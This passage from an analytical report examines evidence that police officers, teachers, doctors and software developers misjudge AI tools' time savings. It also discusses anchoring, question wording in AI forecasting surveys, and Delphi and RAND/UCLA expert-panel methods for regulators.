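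After the trial, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same patrol officers about the tool in *Writing at the speed of hype*. This is the survey in which about half of the users said the tool had saved them time. The officers in the comparison group had kept writing their reports in the usual way, yet they did not differ significantly from the users in how they rated the tool's usefulness, speed and effect on quality. A survey this small could miss a moderate difference, but it suggests that much of the officers' good opinion of the tool did not come from using it.

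The department's supervisors also thought that reports had become noticeably better and more complete. Captain Ian White of the police department in Campbell, California, had told KQED that AI would make reports more accurate. But in the review by Adams et al., supervisors who did not know which reports involved AI saw no overall improvement and gave the AI-assisted reports lower marks for accuracy. Adams's summary, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published, describes the drop as a move from the 50th to about the 36th percentile.

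The finding of lower accuracy marks is less certain than the finding of no improvement. Accuracy was one of six ratings, and its P value of 0.038 would not be significant after a strict correction for six tests. All six ratings favoured the reports written without AI, but a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several of them. The safest conclusion is that blinded raters did not see the improvement that Manchester's supervisors saw.

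British officers may have misjudged a different tool in the same way. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) covers the first version of ADA, which turns the audio of police video calls with domestic abuse victims into draft witness statements. Most users interviewed in Hertfordshire said it had sped up the work. In the force's own data, calls were 13% longer with ADA and each incident took 18.5 minutes more in total, which would add roughly 43 to 67 minutes to a shift.

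This comparison is weaker than the Manchester trial because nobody assigned incidents to ADA at random. Officers were also learning a tool that its developers were still changing. Several officers agreed that the time saving still needed proof, and one said that editing a disjointed draft of a complicated case took longer than writing the statement from scratch.

The police department in Anchorage, Alaska, hoped that Draft One, an AI tool that drafts police reports, would save officers a lot of time. It tried the tool for three months, did not find large savings, and dropped it. Its deputy chief said, in remarks reported by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), that the time officers spent reviewing the drafts reduced the time they saved. This account is useful evidence because a department that wants a tool to work has little reason to report that it doesn't.

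*AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (National Policing Institute, 2026) mentions two randomized studies that found no time savings, but its list of sources contains only the Manchester trial and the follow-up survey of the same officers. The randomized evidence therefore probably comes from one department, using a tool that ran on a 2023 model.

The British government has forecast that PoliceAI, its new national centre, could save 6 million officer hours a year, according to Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year*. The centre will oversee tests of AI tools for accuracy and bias. To check the forecast, it would also have to time officers with and without the tools, before most officers depend on AI.

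### Teachers and lesson planning

Teachers also reported large time savings when the polling company Gallup surveyed 2,232 of them in American public schools in spring 2025 for the Walton Family Foundation. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) reports that those who used AI at least weekly, about three in ten, saved an average of 5.9 hours a week. Gallup multiplied this by the length of the school year and announced a gain of six working weeks.

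Gallup relied on teachers' own estimates rather than timing their work. For each of six tasks, such as making worksheets, grading and administrative work, it asked teachers whether AI saved time, added time or made no difference. Teachers who reported a difference estimated it in hours per week, to the nearest half hour. Gallup then trimmed the extreme answers and added up the rest. A teacher who has just said that AI saves time on a task is unlikely to enter zero, so a saving of 10 minutes may be recorded as 30. If that happened on all six tasks, rounding alone would add two hours a week to the estimated saving.

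Two randomised trials in England compared teachers who used AI with teachers who didn't, or who used it less. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) studied 259 science teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds in 68 schools during the summer term of 2024. In the last five weeks of the ten-week trial, teachers in schools assigned to ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing science lessons for these pupils, compared with 81.5 minutes for teachers asked to avoid generative AI, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. A panel that did not know how the teachers had made their materials found no evidence of a difference in quality.

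The second trial tested Aila, a free lesson planner from Oak National Academy, a public body that produces teaching resources. It ran for ten weeks in autumn 2025 with teachers of 7- to 11-year-olds. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* reports 464 teachers in 108 schools, although the charity's project page lists 86 schools. Teachers asked to use Aila spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes (24%) less than the 3 hours 19 minutes the other teachers spent. Reviewers judged the Aila group's resources to be no worse.

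Earlier users of the same tool had estimated a much larger saving. When Oak launched Aila in September 2024, it said research with about 60 teachers had found savings of around three and a half hours a week on lesson planning, according to Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant*. That is more than the trial's comparison group spent on all its preparation. The early users may have been unusually slow planners or unusually keen, and they were probably comparing Aila with no AI at all, whereas the trial's comparison group could use other AI tools. These differences don't easily explain a fourfold gap, though. The teachers were right that the tool saved time, but they probably greatly overestimated how much.

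The trial's 24% figure also needs some caution. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week. If those lessons normally took as long to prepare as any others, cutting their preparation to nothing would have saved only 7%. To save 24%, teachers must have used Aila for lessons that normally take far longer than average to prepare. This is possible because Aila is for planning from scratch, and most lessons start from existing material.

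However, the times came from the teachers' own weekly diaries, and the teachers knew which group they were in, so those trying the tool may have unintentionally recorded slightly shorter weeks. Teachers who used Aila more saved more time, as one would expect if the saving were real, but they may also have been the ones who liked it best. The Education Endowment Foundation gives the result its "high" security rating. A weekly diary is much better than a guess at the total saving, but not as good as Manchester's computer log.

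In the survey after the trial, fewer than one in five teachers felt that Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning, even though the Aila group recorded less preparation time on average. So teachers do not always exaggerate what AI does for them. By contrast, about half the officers who used Draft One believed in a time saving that did not appear in the log.

Neither trial measured what pupils learned, which is what worries teachers most. In Gallup's survey, 57% of teachers thought that pupils' weekly use of AI would reduce independent thinking, and 52% thought it would reduce critical thinking. They were more hopeful about grades, which 32% expected to rise and 10% expected to fall. Both expectations could be right, since a pupil who hands in AI's work can get better marks while learning less. The Education Endowment Foundation has set up a £2.5 million fund to study how generative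 AI affects learning, including pupils' tendency to hand over their thinking to it.

Gallup found that 24% of teachers who use AI weekly expected it to improve pupils' critical thinking, compared with 10% of teachers who don't use it. The users may have learned from experience, or they may have been more optimistic to begin with, and a single survey cannot distinguish these explanations. A regulator that recruits its panel from teachers who know the tools will therefore get a more hopeful answer than one that recruits from all teachers, without knowing which answer is more accurate.

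### Doctors and lawyers

For doctors, the available comparison is about paperwork. AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. In the summary that the ACLU published, Adams cites a 2026 study by Rotenstein et al. in which scribes saved clinicians about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patients, with no reduction in work after hours. The clinicians had chosen to take part, and the saving was less than 3% of their scheduled time. A doctor who says a scribe has freed up their evenings may be right about their own case, but this evidence suggests that their experience is not typical.

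That comparison doesn't include a forecast, so it cannot show whether doctors tend to expect too much or too little. It also covers a chore that few doctors would mind losing. Diagnosis is part of what gives doctors their income and standing, so they have a reason to underrate a machine that does it. A regulator that found a bias in doctors' opinions of scribes could not assume the same bias in their opinions of a diagnostic tool. It would have to ask doctors to forecast the tool's accuracy on a set of cases before they saw the results, then compare the forecasts with the results.

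The best-tested forecast from a lawyer is about police reports. In 2024 Rebecca Baum, an assistant district attorney in San Mateo County, California, told KQED that her main concern about Draft One was what body-camera audio misses, such as a witness's demeanour, an injury or signs that somebody is drunk. The evidence so far fits her prediction. In the later blind review, supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, but only the difference in accuracy was statistically significant by itself. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's interviewees also said that ADA's witness statements commonly left out information.

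Baum's professional stake probably helped with the prediction. Prosecutors must turn over information that suggests a person might be innocent, so they have good reason to think about what a report leaves out. Baum also based the prediction on how the tool works, since a program that works from a transcript cannot describe a bruise nobody mentioned. Experts may be better at this kind of prediction than at estimating how many minutes a tool saves.

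None of this tests lawyers' views of AI that does legal work, such as drafting contracts or searching case law. Those tools compete with the lawyers being asked about them, as diagnostic tools do with doctors. The opposing letters to the federal evidence committee don't test those views either, because nobody had a count to compare them with.

### Software developers, who forecast, worked and looked back

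The clearest comparison of belief and measurement comes from an experiment with software developers, who are outside the four fields. The same people gave a forecast, did the work and then said how they thought it had gone. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the experiment from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

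Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Dubach (2026) recounts that they actually took 19% longer with AI, yet still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Months of experience with the tools had hardly changed their opinion. If a regulator had asked these experienced developers how AI affected their speed, they would have confidently said that it made them faster when it had slowed them down.

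The result is also dated. METR (2026), which gives the original slowdown as 20%, reports on a new experiment that began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In the raw data, AI sped up developers who returned from the first study by 18% and new recruits by 4%, both with wide uncertainty. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI on some tasks. People who refuse to give up a tool are probably those who gain most from it, so the experiment probably understates the benefit. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier but cannot say how much more.

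This problem will probably spread to other occupations. Once most officers in a police department rely on AI drafts, few will agree to write reports without them for a comparison, and those who do will not be typical. A regulator that wants to measure AI's effects should do so early, because later it will have only opinions to go on.

### Why people misjudged the tools

Self-interest could explain the officers' answers, since they want less paperwork, but some other explanations fit the evidence at least as well.

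A general lack of knowledge about AI does not explain why people overrate the tools. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that only 18% of American teachers surveyed in early 2026 said school administrators had given them formal guidance on using AI. But the teachers who had never used AI were the least hopeful about it, and the developers misjudged the tools even though they were working on code they knew well.

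Almost nobody who uses AI finds out how long the same work would have taken without it. An officer who writes a report with AI, for example, never learns how long it would have taken to write unaided, so officers, like developers, get no feedback that would correct their estimates of the time saved. The surgeons who estimated their own operating times were right on average, probably because a surgeon finds out after every operation how long it took.

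The systems tested are now outdated, which is a good reason to doubt that these measurements still hold. But that does not explain the errors, because the Manchester officers were wrong about the version of Draft One they had just used, and METR's developers were wrong about the tools of early 2025. The age of the system matters more for forecasts, because a forecast can be wrong for one year and right for the next. The developers' original guess of 24% may be closer to the truth today than when they made it. A regulator asking for a forecast should therefore state the date and, if it can, the version of the tool.

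Officers may also have been judging something slightly different from what the researchers measured. Draft One writes only the narrative part of a report. Adams and colleagues point out that officers must also make separate entries for every person they spoke to and every piece of evidence. If the narrative is a small part of the work, an officer could be right that the tool speeds up the narrative, even though the total time barely changes. The tool's drafting is also the most visible part of the process. One officer in Axon's article compares a report that takes 25 to 30 minutes with a draft that appears in a few seconds, and does not mention the time it takes to check the draft.

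Matthew Barter, the Manchester police lieutenant who worked on the trial, offers another explanation, which is that officers mistake reduced effort for saved time. He told Proof News that the tool leaves officers with "a lot less thinking to do" and that this feels like saving time. In Hertfordshire, officers said that not having to type let them pay more attention to the witness, and one with dyslexia described a huge saving. Barter's explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. A researcher could easily do so by asking about effort and time separately and checking only the time against the log.

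If Barter is right, officers who said AI saved them time were noticing that the work was less tiring. That is a real benefit, and a police department might reasonably pay for it. But Adams told RTI International that writing is a form of thinking, and that officers who only review a report will probably remember less of the event. A department that recorded only "saves 20 minutes" would miss both the benefit and the possible drawback.

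Self-interest could still play some part. Adams attributed the officers' belief to confirmation bias, because they badly needed a time-saving tool and had been promised one. But METR's developers, who were not defending their occupation or selling anything, overrated AI just as clearly, so self-interest is not needed to explain the mistake. Manchester's supervisors, who had fewer reports of their own to write, also thought the tool had improved the reports.

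Officers' interests also conflict. An officer gains from less paperwork, but a police force that needs less labour may hire fewer officers. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that probably at least half of a police department's workload could be automated, and that understaffed departments were moving money from hiring to technology. Sergeant Aaron Cross, president of the deputies' union in Pima County, Arizona, called the workload claim absurd. His union had helped to defeat a $45 million AI contract, partly because it feared the contract would reduce the budget for hiring and keeping officers. Smith had an interest in a high figure and Cross in a low one, and neither had a measurement of how much police work AI can do.

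The main gap in the evidence is that the beliefs researchers have tested are nearly all about tools that take over a chore, whose benefits people tended to overstate. People would probably understate the benefits of tools that threaten their jobs or are used to supervise them, but these comparisons cannot confirm that. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) describes two randomised trials of AI that reviews officers' body-camera video, with "mixed but positive" results. A regulator could ask officers to forecast the effects of a tool like that and of a report-drafting tool, before trials of both. If officers were too optimistic about the drafting tool and too pessimistic about the video-review tool, self-interest would explain their errors much better than relief or ignorance.

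A survey of general attitudes cannot replace such a test. In October 2025, Mark43, which sells software to public safety agencies, commissioned a survey of 487 American first responders and 49 British police professionals. The New Zealand Police Association reports that 93% supported the use of AI. Because people can support a tool for many reasons, no measurement could prove those respondents wrong.

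Officers can also form opinions of a tool without using it. In Manchester, officers in the comparison group had not worked with Draft One, yet they thought about as highly of it as their colleagues who had. Axon had announced the product, along with the 82% figure, less than a month before the trial began, which may have influenced their views.

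## How a first number or the wording of a question pulls the answer

If Axon's 82% figure did influence the Manchester officers, it was a case of anchoring, which psychologists have studied for fifty years. The best-known experiment is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Each participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Although the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, the median estimate was 25 among people who saw the 10 and 45 among people who saw the 65.

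### Why the estimate stays near the number

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number and adjust too little. If the number seems implausible, they move away from it and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose an officer would believe any answer from 30 to 120 to the report question. With the same knowledge, the officer would answer about 30 after starting from a vendor's figure of 5, and about 120 after starting from a critic's figure of 300.

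A competing explanation is that the number brings to mind facts that fit it. An officer who reads "5 in 1,000" would remember the drafts that needed no changes, while one who reads "300 in 1,000" would remember the draft that got the suspect's name wrong.

Neither explanation has done well in recent tests. If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no effect of time in four studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that gave either half or twice the true length. Their estimates averaged 1,567 kilometres longer after the high hints, with or without a time limit. That study is a weak test by itself, because people under the time limit did not report feeling more hurried, but the other three found no effect of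 time either. Röseler and colleagues report that earlier experiments had already falsified the account based on recalled facts. The anchoring effect is therefore better established than any explanation of it, so a remedy that sounds right in theory still needs its own test.

### How strong the pull is, and whether expertise protects

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. In the earlier invented example, experts' guesses had a standard deviation of 30 errors per 1,000, so an effect of that size would mean a gap of about 25 errors per 1,000 between experts who saw a high figure and those who saw a low one. The effect stays large after a correction for publication bias, but it varies so much between studies that the average does not reliably predict the effect in any single consultation.

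The meta-analysis also suggests that the effect is weaker, or absent, when the number is random, so Tversky and Kahneman's wheel is a slightly misleading model for a regulator. Numbers that just happen to be nearby seem to have little effect, as Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* argues. *Anchoring in Economics*, which combines 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, found a moderate effect that was smaller than early studies had reported. A regulator therefore needs to watch for any figure that looks like an answer, but not for incidental numbers such as the page numbers in a briefing pack.

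Arbitrary starting points can also shift experts' judgements. Röseler and colleagues list judges' decisions and experts' estimates of house prices as examples. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis of experiments on legal decisions, such as damages and prison terms. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one, probably because studies without a control group compared a high number with a low number instead of with no number.

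Knowledge may reduce anchoring somewhat. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, people who felt they knew more about a question were less affected by the anchor. But people who feel knowledgeable may not be experts, and an expert in one task may be a novice in another. Bolger and Wright (2016) argue in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future* that experts judge uncertainty well only if the task resembles their normal work and they can learn from its results. Officers write reports every day, but they rarely find out which errors mattered in court, and their job never requires them to estimate a rate per 1,000, so they may be quite easy to anchor on the report question.

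A regulator has to deal with anchoring by changing its procedure, because it can't tell which experts resist anchors. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that researchers cannot reliably measure how prone an individual is to anchoring.

### Where a consultation picks up its anchors

A consultation on AI can introduce an anchor at almost any stage. The examples below are invented.

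| Source of the anchor | How it might look in the report question |
|---|---|
| The vendor's headline figure | The briefing pack opens with "fewer than 5 in 1,000 reports needed correction" |
| The regulator's draft estimate | "We provisionally estimate 40 in 1,000. Do you agree?" |
| The first speaker | A police chief opens the meeting by guessing "maybe ten" |
| The scale offered | The answer boxes are 0–5, 6–10, 11–20 and "over 20", so 30 looks extreme |
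| The order of questions | The previous question asks for the worst AI error the expert has ever seen |
| Last year's answer | "The 2025 panel said 60" |

These anchors will not all be equally strong, because an anchor matters less when it measures something different from the quantity in question, according to the meta-analysis. Axon's 82% should therefore pull forecasts of time saved more than estimates of errors. The first speaker's number is a special problem for committees, where the order of voting can also pull later answers toward earlier ones.

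### Asking AI researchers for a year or for a probability

A question can pull an answer even if it doesn't suggest one. The best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the newest round with published results, which 2,778 AI researchers answered in October 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

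The survey asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave some of them a probability, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take to reach it. It gave others a number of years, such as 20, and asked how likely machines were to be able to do this by then. Both versions measure how the probability rises over time, so they should produce the same forecast. But the 50% point was 17 years away for researchers who answered with a number of years and 34 years away for those who answered with a probability.

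The combined forecast had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 round, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The choice between two equivalent questions therefore changed the forecast more than the events between the two rounds did.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. The survey asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The researchers nevertheless gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116, which is 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

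*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this gap to the framing. Grace and colleagues are more cautious, because the questions differed in other ways. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after researchers had been asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

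Nobody knows whether asking for a year or asking for a probability gives better forecasts. The choice affected the answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 round, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found the same effect in a 2019 survey and called for research on which version is more accurate. The dates from these surveys are now old, and newer panels exist, such as the one described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). But a regulator that asks doctors when AI will be able to read scans unaided will face the same problem. It should ask a random half of the panel for a year and the other half for a probability, then publish both answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* similarly recommends reporting a range, 2048 to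 2103 for full automation, rather than a single median year.

Estimates of rare events are probably even more sensitive to wording. AI Impacts describes a study in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. The study changed both the examples and the format, so we can't tell which mattered. AI Impacts also knows of no other study that has found the effect. A regulator that asks how often an AI-drafted report will lead to a wrongful conviction should still try more than one format.

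Some changes in wording don't affect the answers. When Grace and colleagues added an example about biased AI to a question on safety research, the answers stayed the same. It is hard to predict which changes will matter.

A regulator can also misreport the answers to a carefully worded question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. Its report presented the answers as the experts' own probabilities for that scenario, which they had not given. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

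### Grant reviewers and invented scores

In the AI surveys, researchers answered alone. An experiment on grant reviewers tested what happens when experts see one another's scores. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, recruited 277 faculty and research staff at US medical schools to score 47 proposals for using computation on a health problem. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores presented as coming from other reviewers. The experimenters had invented these scores and placed the whole range above or below the reviewer's own score. The reviewers could then change their score.

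Reviewers who saw invented scores changed their own score in 47% of 393 cases. Nearly all the changes were by one point, towards the invented scores. In a control group of 30 reviewers who saw only their own score again, nobody changed it.

The stated expertise of the other reviewers made almost no difference. Reviewers changed their scores 46.5% of the time when told the other scores came from life scientists with interests like their own, and 47.2% of the time when told they came from data scientists. If anything, opinions from another discipline should count for more, because people with different training are less likely to make the same mistakes. The experiment did not test whether experts would treat a vendor's figure like an independent one, which might worry a regulator, because both descriptions were of respectable scientists.

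Women changed their scores about 12 percentage points more often than men, although their original scores were no further from those of other reviewers and they spent as long on each review. Reviewers with more highly cited work changed their scores less often. If a panel revises its estimates after seeing everyone's numbers, the final answer may therefore be closer to the views of men and senior people, even if they know no more than the others.

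### Telling anchoring from learning

The reviewers may have been right to change their minds, because several experts who disagree with you may have noticed something you missed. The standard rule for combining two independent estimates is to weight each by 1/*s*², where *s* is its typical error. Suppose an officer guesses that 1,000 reports contain 40 errors, with an *s* of 20, and then reads that a count of real reports found 80.

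- If the count is as reliable as the guess, the officer should move halfway, to 60.
- If the count's *s* is 40, it deserves a weight of one fifth, and the officer should move to 48.
- If the figure has no basis at all, the officer should stay at 40.

By this standard the grant reviewers were, if anything, reluctant to change their scores. Those who saw invented scores moved their own by about half a point on average, counting those who made no change. The middle of the invented range was on average 2.75 points from their original scores, so they moved about a fifth of the distance. Teplitskiy and colleagues decline to say whether this was too much or too little, because nobody knew how good the proposals really were.

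A regulator can measure how far its own briefing pack moves people by randomising the figure in it. Half of the experts get a pack with one published estimate, and the other half get an otherwise identical pack with a different one. The regulator then calculates

pull = (difference between the two groups' average estimates) / (difference between the two figures).

A pull of 0 means the experts ignored the figure, and 1 means they copied it. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment it was 20/55, or about 0.36. Suppose 15 experts read a vendor's figure of 20 errors in 1,000, another 15 read a critic's figure of 120, and their average estimates are 50 and 85. The estimates differ by 35 and the figures by 100, so the pull is 0.35. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 30, the 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.56, so the figure clearly affected the estimates. With only five experts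 in each group, the interval would include zero, so the test suits a survey better than a committee of ten.

The regulator should compare the pull with the weight the figure deserves. A pull of 0.35 would be reasonable for a careful count but far too high for a number from a marketing survey. To find out whether experts are responding to the evidence, the regulator could also tell a random half of each group how the vendor or critic produced the figure. If the method was poor and the explanation does not reduce the pull, the experts are responding to the number alone.

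Both figures should be real, because an invented one might mislead people after the consultation. If only one figure exists, the regulator can leave it out of half the packs. If the figure sways the other experts' estimates too much, the regulator can then use the estimates from the experts who didn't see it. Teplitskiy and colleagues took a similar precaution by basing the awards on the reviewers' original scores.

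### Which remedies work

The safest remedy is to collect each expert's estimate privately, before anyone sees the briefing pack or hears a colleague's guess, because numbers seen later can't influence an estimate already on record. Experts can still revise their estimates, as they do after the feedback between Delphi rounds, but the regulator should keep the first answers to see what changed. Collecting estimates early doesn't remove the influence of a figure the experts already know from the news.

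If a figure is already known, the best option is to ask experts why it might be wrong before they give their own estimate. In an experiment published in 2000, Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues had German car mechanics and dealers value a used car after hearing a high or low price. The price affected their valuations much less if they first had to say why it might be wrong. The experiment was small, but the metastudy also found that debiasing reduced anchoring.

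There is less evidence for asking experts for their lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess. This order prevents the best guess from anchoring the range. Researchers have tested it as part of a four-step question, mainly to correct ranges that are too narrow. It may not do much against a vendor's figure, which could pull the lowest and highest values toward it as well.

Telling experts to ignore the figure does not seem to be enough. According to *Anchoring and Adjustment*, people who were told to avoid anchoring still anchored. Putting a page break between the figure and the question also made little or no difference in the metastudy. The meta-analysis of past studies suggests that paying for accuracy weakens anchoring, but the metastudy, which tested this directly, found little or no effect and is probably the better guide. People anchored more when they had other things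 on their minds, so a regulator that wants a doctor's estimate should book an hour of the doctor's time instead of sending a form to fill in between patients.

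## The Delphi method

The Delphi method lets experts see one another's estimates and reasons without knowing whose they are. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the late 1940s and early 1950s, when researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, wanted better forecasts of how technology would affect war. They named it after the oracle at Delphi.

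The RAND researchers replaced meetings with a series of questionnaires to avoid a common problem with meetings, where a confident or senior person can talk others out of a correct opinion. On the report question, for example, a sergeant whose estimate is 80 in 1,000 may keep quiet once a police chief has guessed 10.

### From choosing the panel to the last round

The organisers pick the panel by hand. Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, preferred people with broad expertise because he thought they could see more of the problem than "extreme specialists". The panel is not a random sample, so if 80% of twenty police officers on it agree with a statement, it doesn't follow that 80% of all officers would.

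Some studies start with open questions, so the experts can suggest what the survey should cover. Officers and lawyers might point out kinds of error that the regulator had not thought of, such as a report that leaves out an injury.

Each expert then answers the main questions alone and explains their answers. If an answer is a number, the organisers can also ask for a range. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes a version in which experts give the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and three values in between. For example, an officer might say that between 10 and 200 reports in 1,000 will contain an error that matters, with a middle estimate of 50. The officer might then give a one-in-four chance of fewer than 30 and a one-in-four chance of more than 90.

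Next, the organisers send each expert a summary, which usually shows the median, the spread, the expert's own answer and the other experts' reasons, without names. In RAND's original version, experts whose answers fell outside a certain range also had to explain why. That rule brings out the minority's reasons, but it also makes agreeing with the majority less work.

The experts can now revise their answers. Because their answers are anonymous, nobody loses face by changing their mind. Anonymity also hides seniority, which *BARD* (2020) notes may reflect personality or background more than skill. Most changes happen in the second round.

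The organisers need a rule for when to stop. They can stop when answers no longer change, when the panel reaches consensus, or after a fixed number of rounds. Khodyakov and colleagues say that two or three rounds are generally enough. With more rounds, people drop out, and some of those who disagree may change their answers just to get the survey over with.

Dropouts can raise the level of agreement even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose six of ten experts agree with a statement, and two of the four who disagree leave before the last round. Agreement rises from 60% to 75%, which is enough for some definitions of consensus. A regulator should therefore fix the number of rounds in advance and report how the people who left had answered. Stopping as soon as the experts agree is riskier, because that amounts to repeating the question until they do.

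Some online versions have no rounds. Experts log in when they like, see the group's current answer and change their own as often as they want. Khodyakov and colleagues report that results are similar to those of ordinary Delphi surveys and that fewer people may drop out. But the first few people to answer set the number everyone else sees, so a regulator worried about anchoring should prefer separate rounds.

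### What counts as consensus

Researchers define consensus in many ways, and the definition they choose can determine whether a panel is judged to have reached it. Suppose nine experts rate the statement "Officers who reread an AI-drafted report will catch the errors that matter" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Their ratings are 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9.

| Rule | How the nine ratings do | Result |
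|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of ratings are above 7 | 3 of 9 (33%) | No consensus |
| At least 90% of ratings are within one point of the median | 5 of 9 (56%) | No consensus |
| The median is 7 or more, and the panel does not have both three ratings of 1–3 and three of 7–9 | Median 7, with only two ratings of 1–3 | The panel supports the statement |

The last rule is common for nine-person medical panels. A regulator that chose its rule after seeing these answers could truthfully report either that the panel supported the statement or that the panel failed to agree. A regulator should therefore publish its rule before the first round.

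For a question with a numerical answer, a regulator may not need a consensus rule and can publish the median and the spread. If half the panel expects 20 bad reports in 1,000 and the other half expects 150, that disagreement is important, and pushing the panel towards 85 would hide it. A variant called policy Delphi recruits people with opposing views to find out where they disagree.

### The RAND/UCLA version, with a meeting between ratings

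In the 1980s RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adapted the method to find out whether doctors were operating on patients who did not need surgery. Clinical trials seldom cover every kind of patient a doctor sees, so the researchers wanted to combine the trial evidence with doctors' judgement. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains the procedure.

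The organisers review the research and write a list of patient descriptions, usually 200 to 3,000 of them. Each panellist rates at home, from 1 to 9, how far the benefits of a treatment outweigh its harms for each kind of patient. The panel then meets for a day or two. Each panellist gets a sheet showing their own ratings and the spread of the group's, and a moderator focuses the discussion on the cases where panellists disagree. Each panellist then rates every case again in private.

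The panelists do not have to agree. The meeting is meant to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding, such as two doctors reading "severe" differently. A case with a median rating of 7 to 9 counts as appropriate, and one with a median of 1 to 3 counts as inappropriate. Cases in between count as uncertain, as does any case on which the panel is sharply divided, whatever its median.

Part of the improvement after a meeting may have simple causes. *The consistency of panelists' appropriateness ratings*, a study of a panel on rectal cancer, found that 5.62% of ratings for treatment before surgery were logically inconsistent in the first round, compared with 2.25% in the second round, after the meeting. The second round had no inconsistencies between cases printed on the same page. A regulator could get some of the benefit by putting similar questions next to each other.

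Researchers have also checked the judgements of panels using this version against what happened to patients. Broder, Gibbs and Yermilov (2022), in *An Adaptation of the RAND/UCLA Modified Delphi Panel Method*, describe studies of heart patients for whom a panel's criteria favoured surgery or a similar procedure. Those who had it were less likely to die or suffer chest pain than those who received only drugs. Broder and colleagues work for a consulting firm that runs such panels, but other researchers did the studies they cite. These studies are good evidence that a panel can make useful judgements when it starts from a strong body of research.

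Panels are less reliable when the research is weak. Broder and colleagues report that separate panels agreed with one another 90% of the time when they had evidence from randomised trials, and 70 to 80% of the time when they had weaker evidence. Fitch and colleagues report that three panels on hysterectomy agreed with one another less than three panels on heart procedures did, where the evidence was much better. There is little trial evidence on most questions about AI in public services. A regulator should therefore expect a second panel to give somewhat different answers, and for an important decision it could run two panels to see how much they differ.

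Panelists are not anonymous in the meeting, so the police chief's presence can again influence the sergeant. Fitch and colleagues think a good moderator can largely control the resulting bias. The private second rating also protects the sergeant, who can avoid taking a position in the meeting and still write down 80.

### Whether professions move closer together

The best evidence on this comes from an English experiment on doctors' treatment choices. In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) divided 346 general practitioners (GPs) and mental health professionals into 20 groups. Participants rated four treatments for chronic fatigue, irritable bowel syndrome and back pain from 1 to 9 in 64 scenarios, saw their group's ratings, and then rated everything again. Sixteen groups met to discuss the ratings before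 the second round, and four did everything by post.

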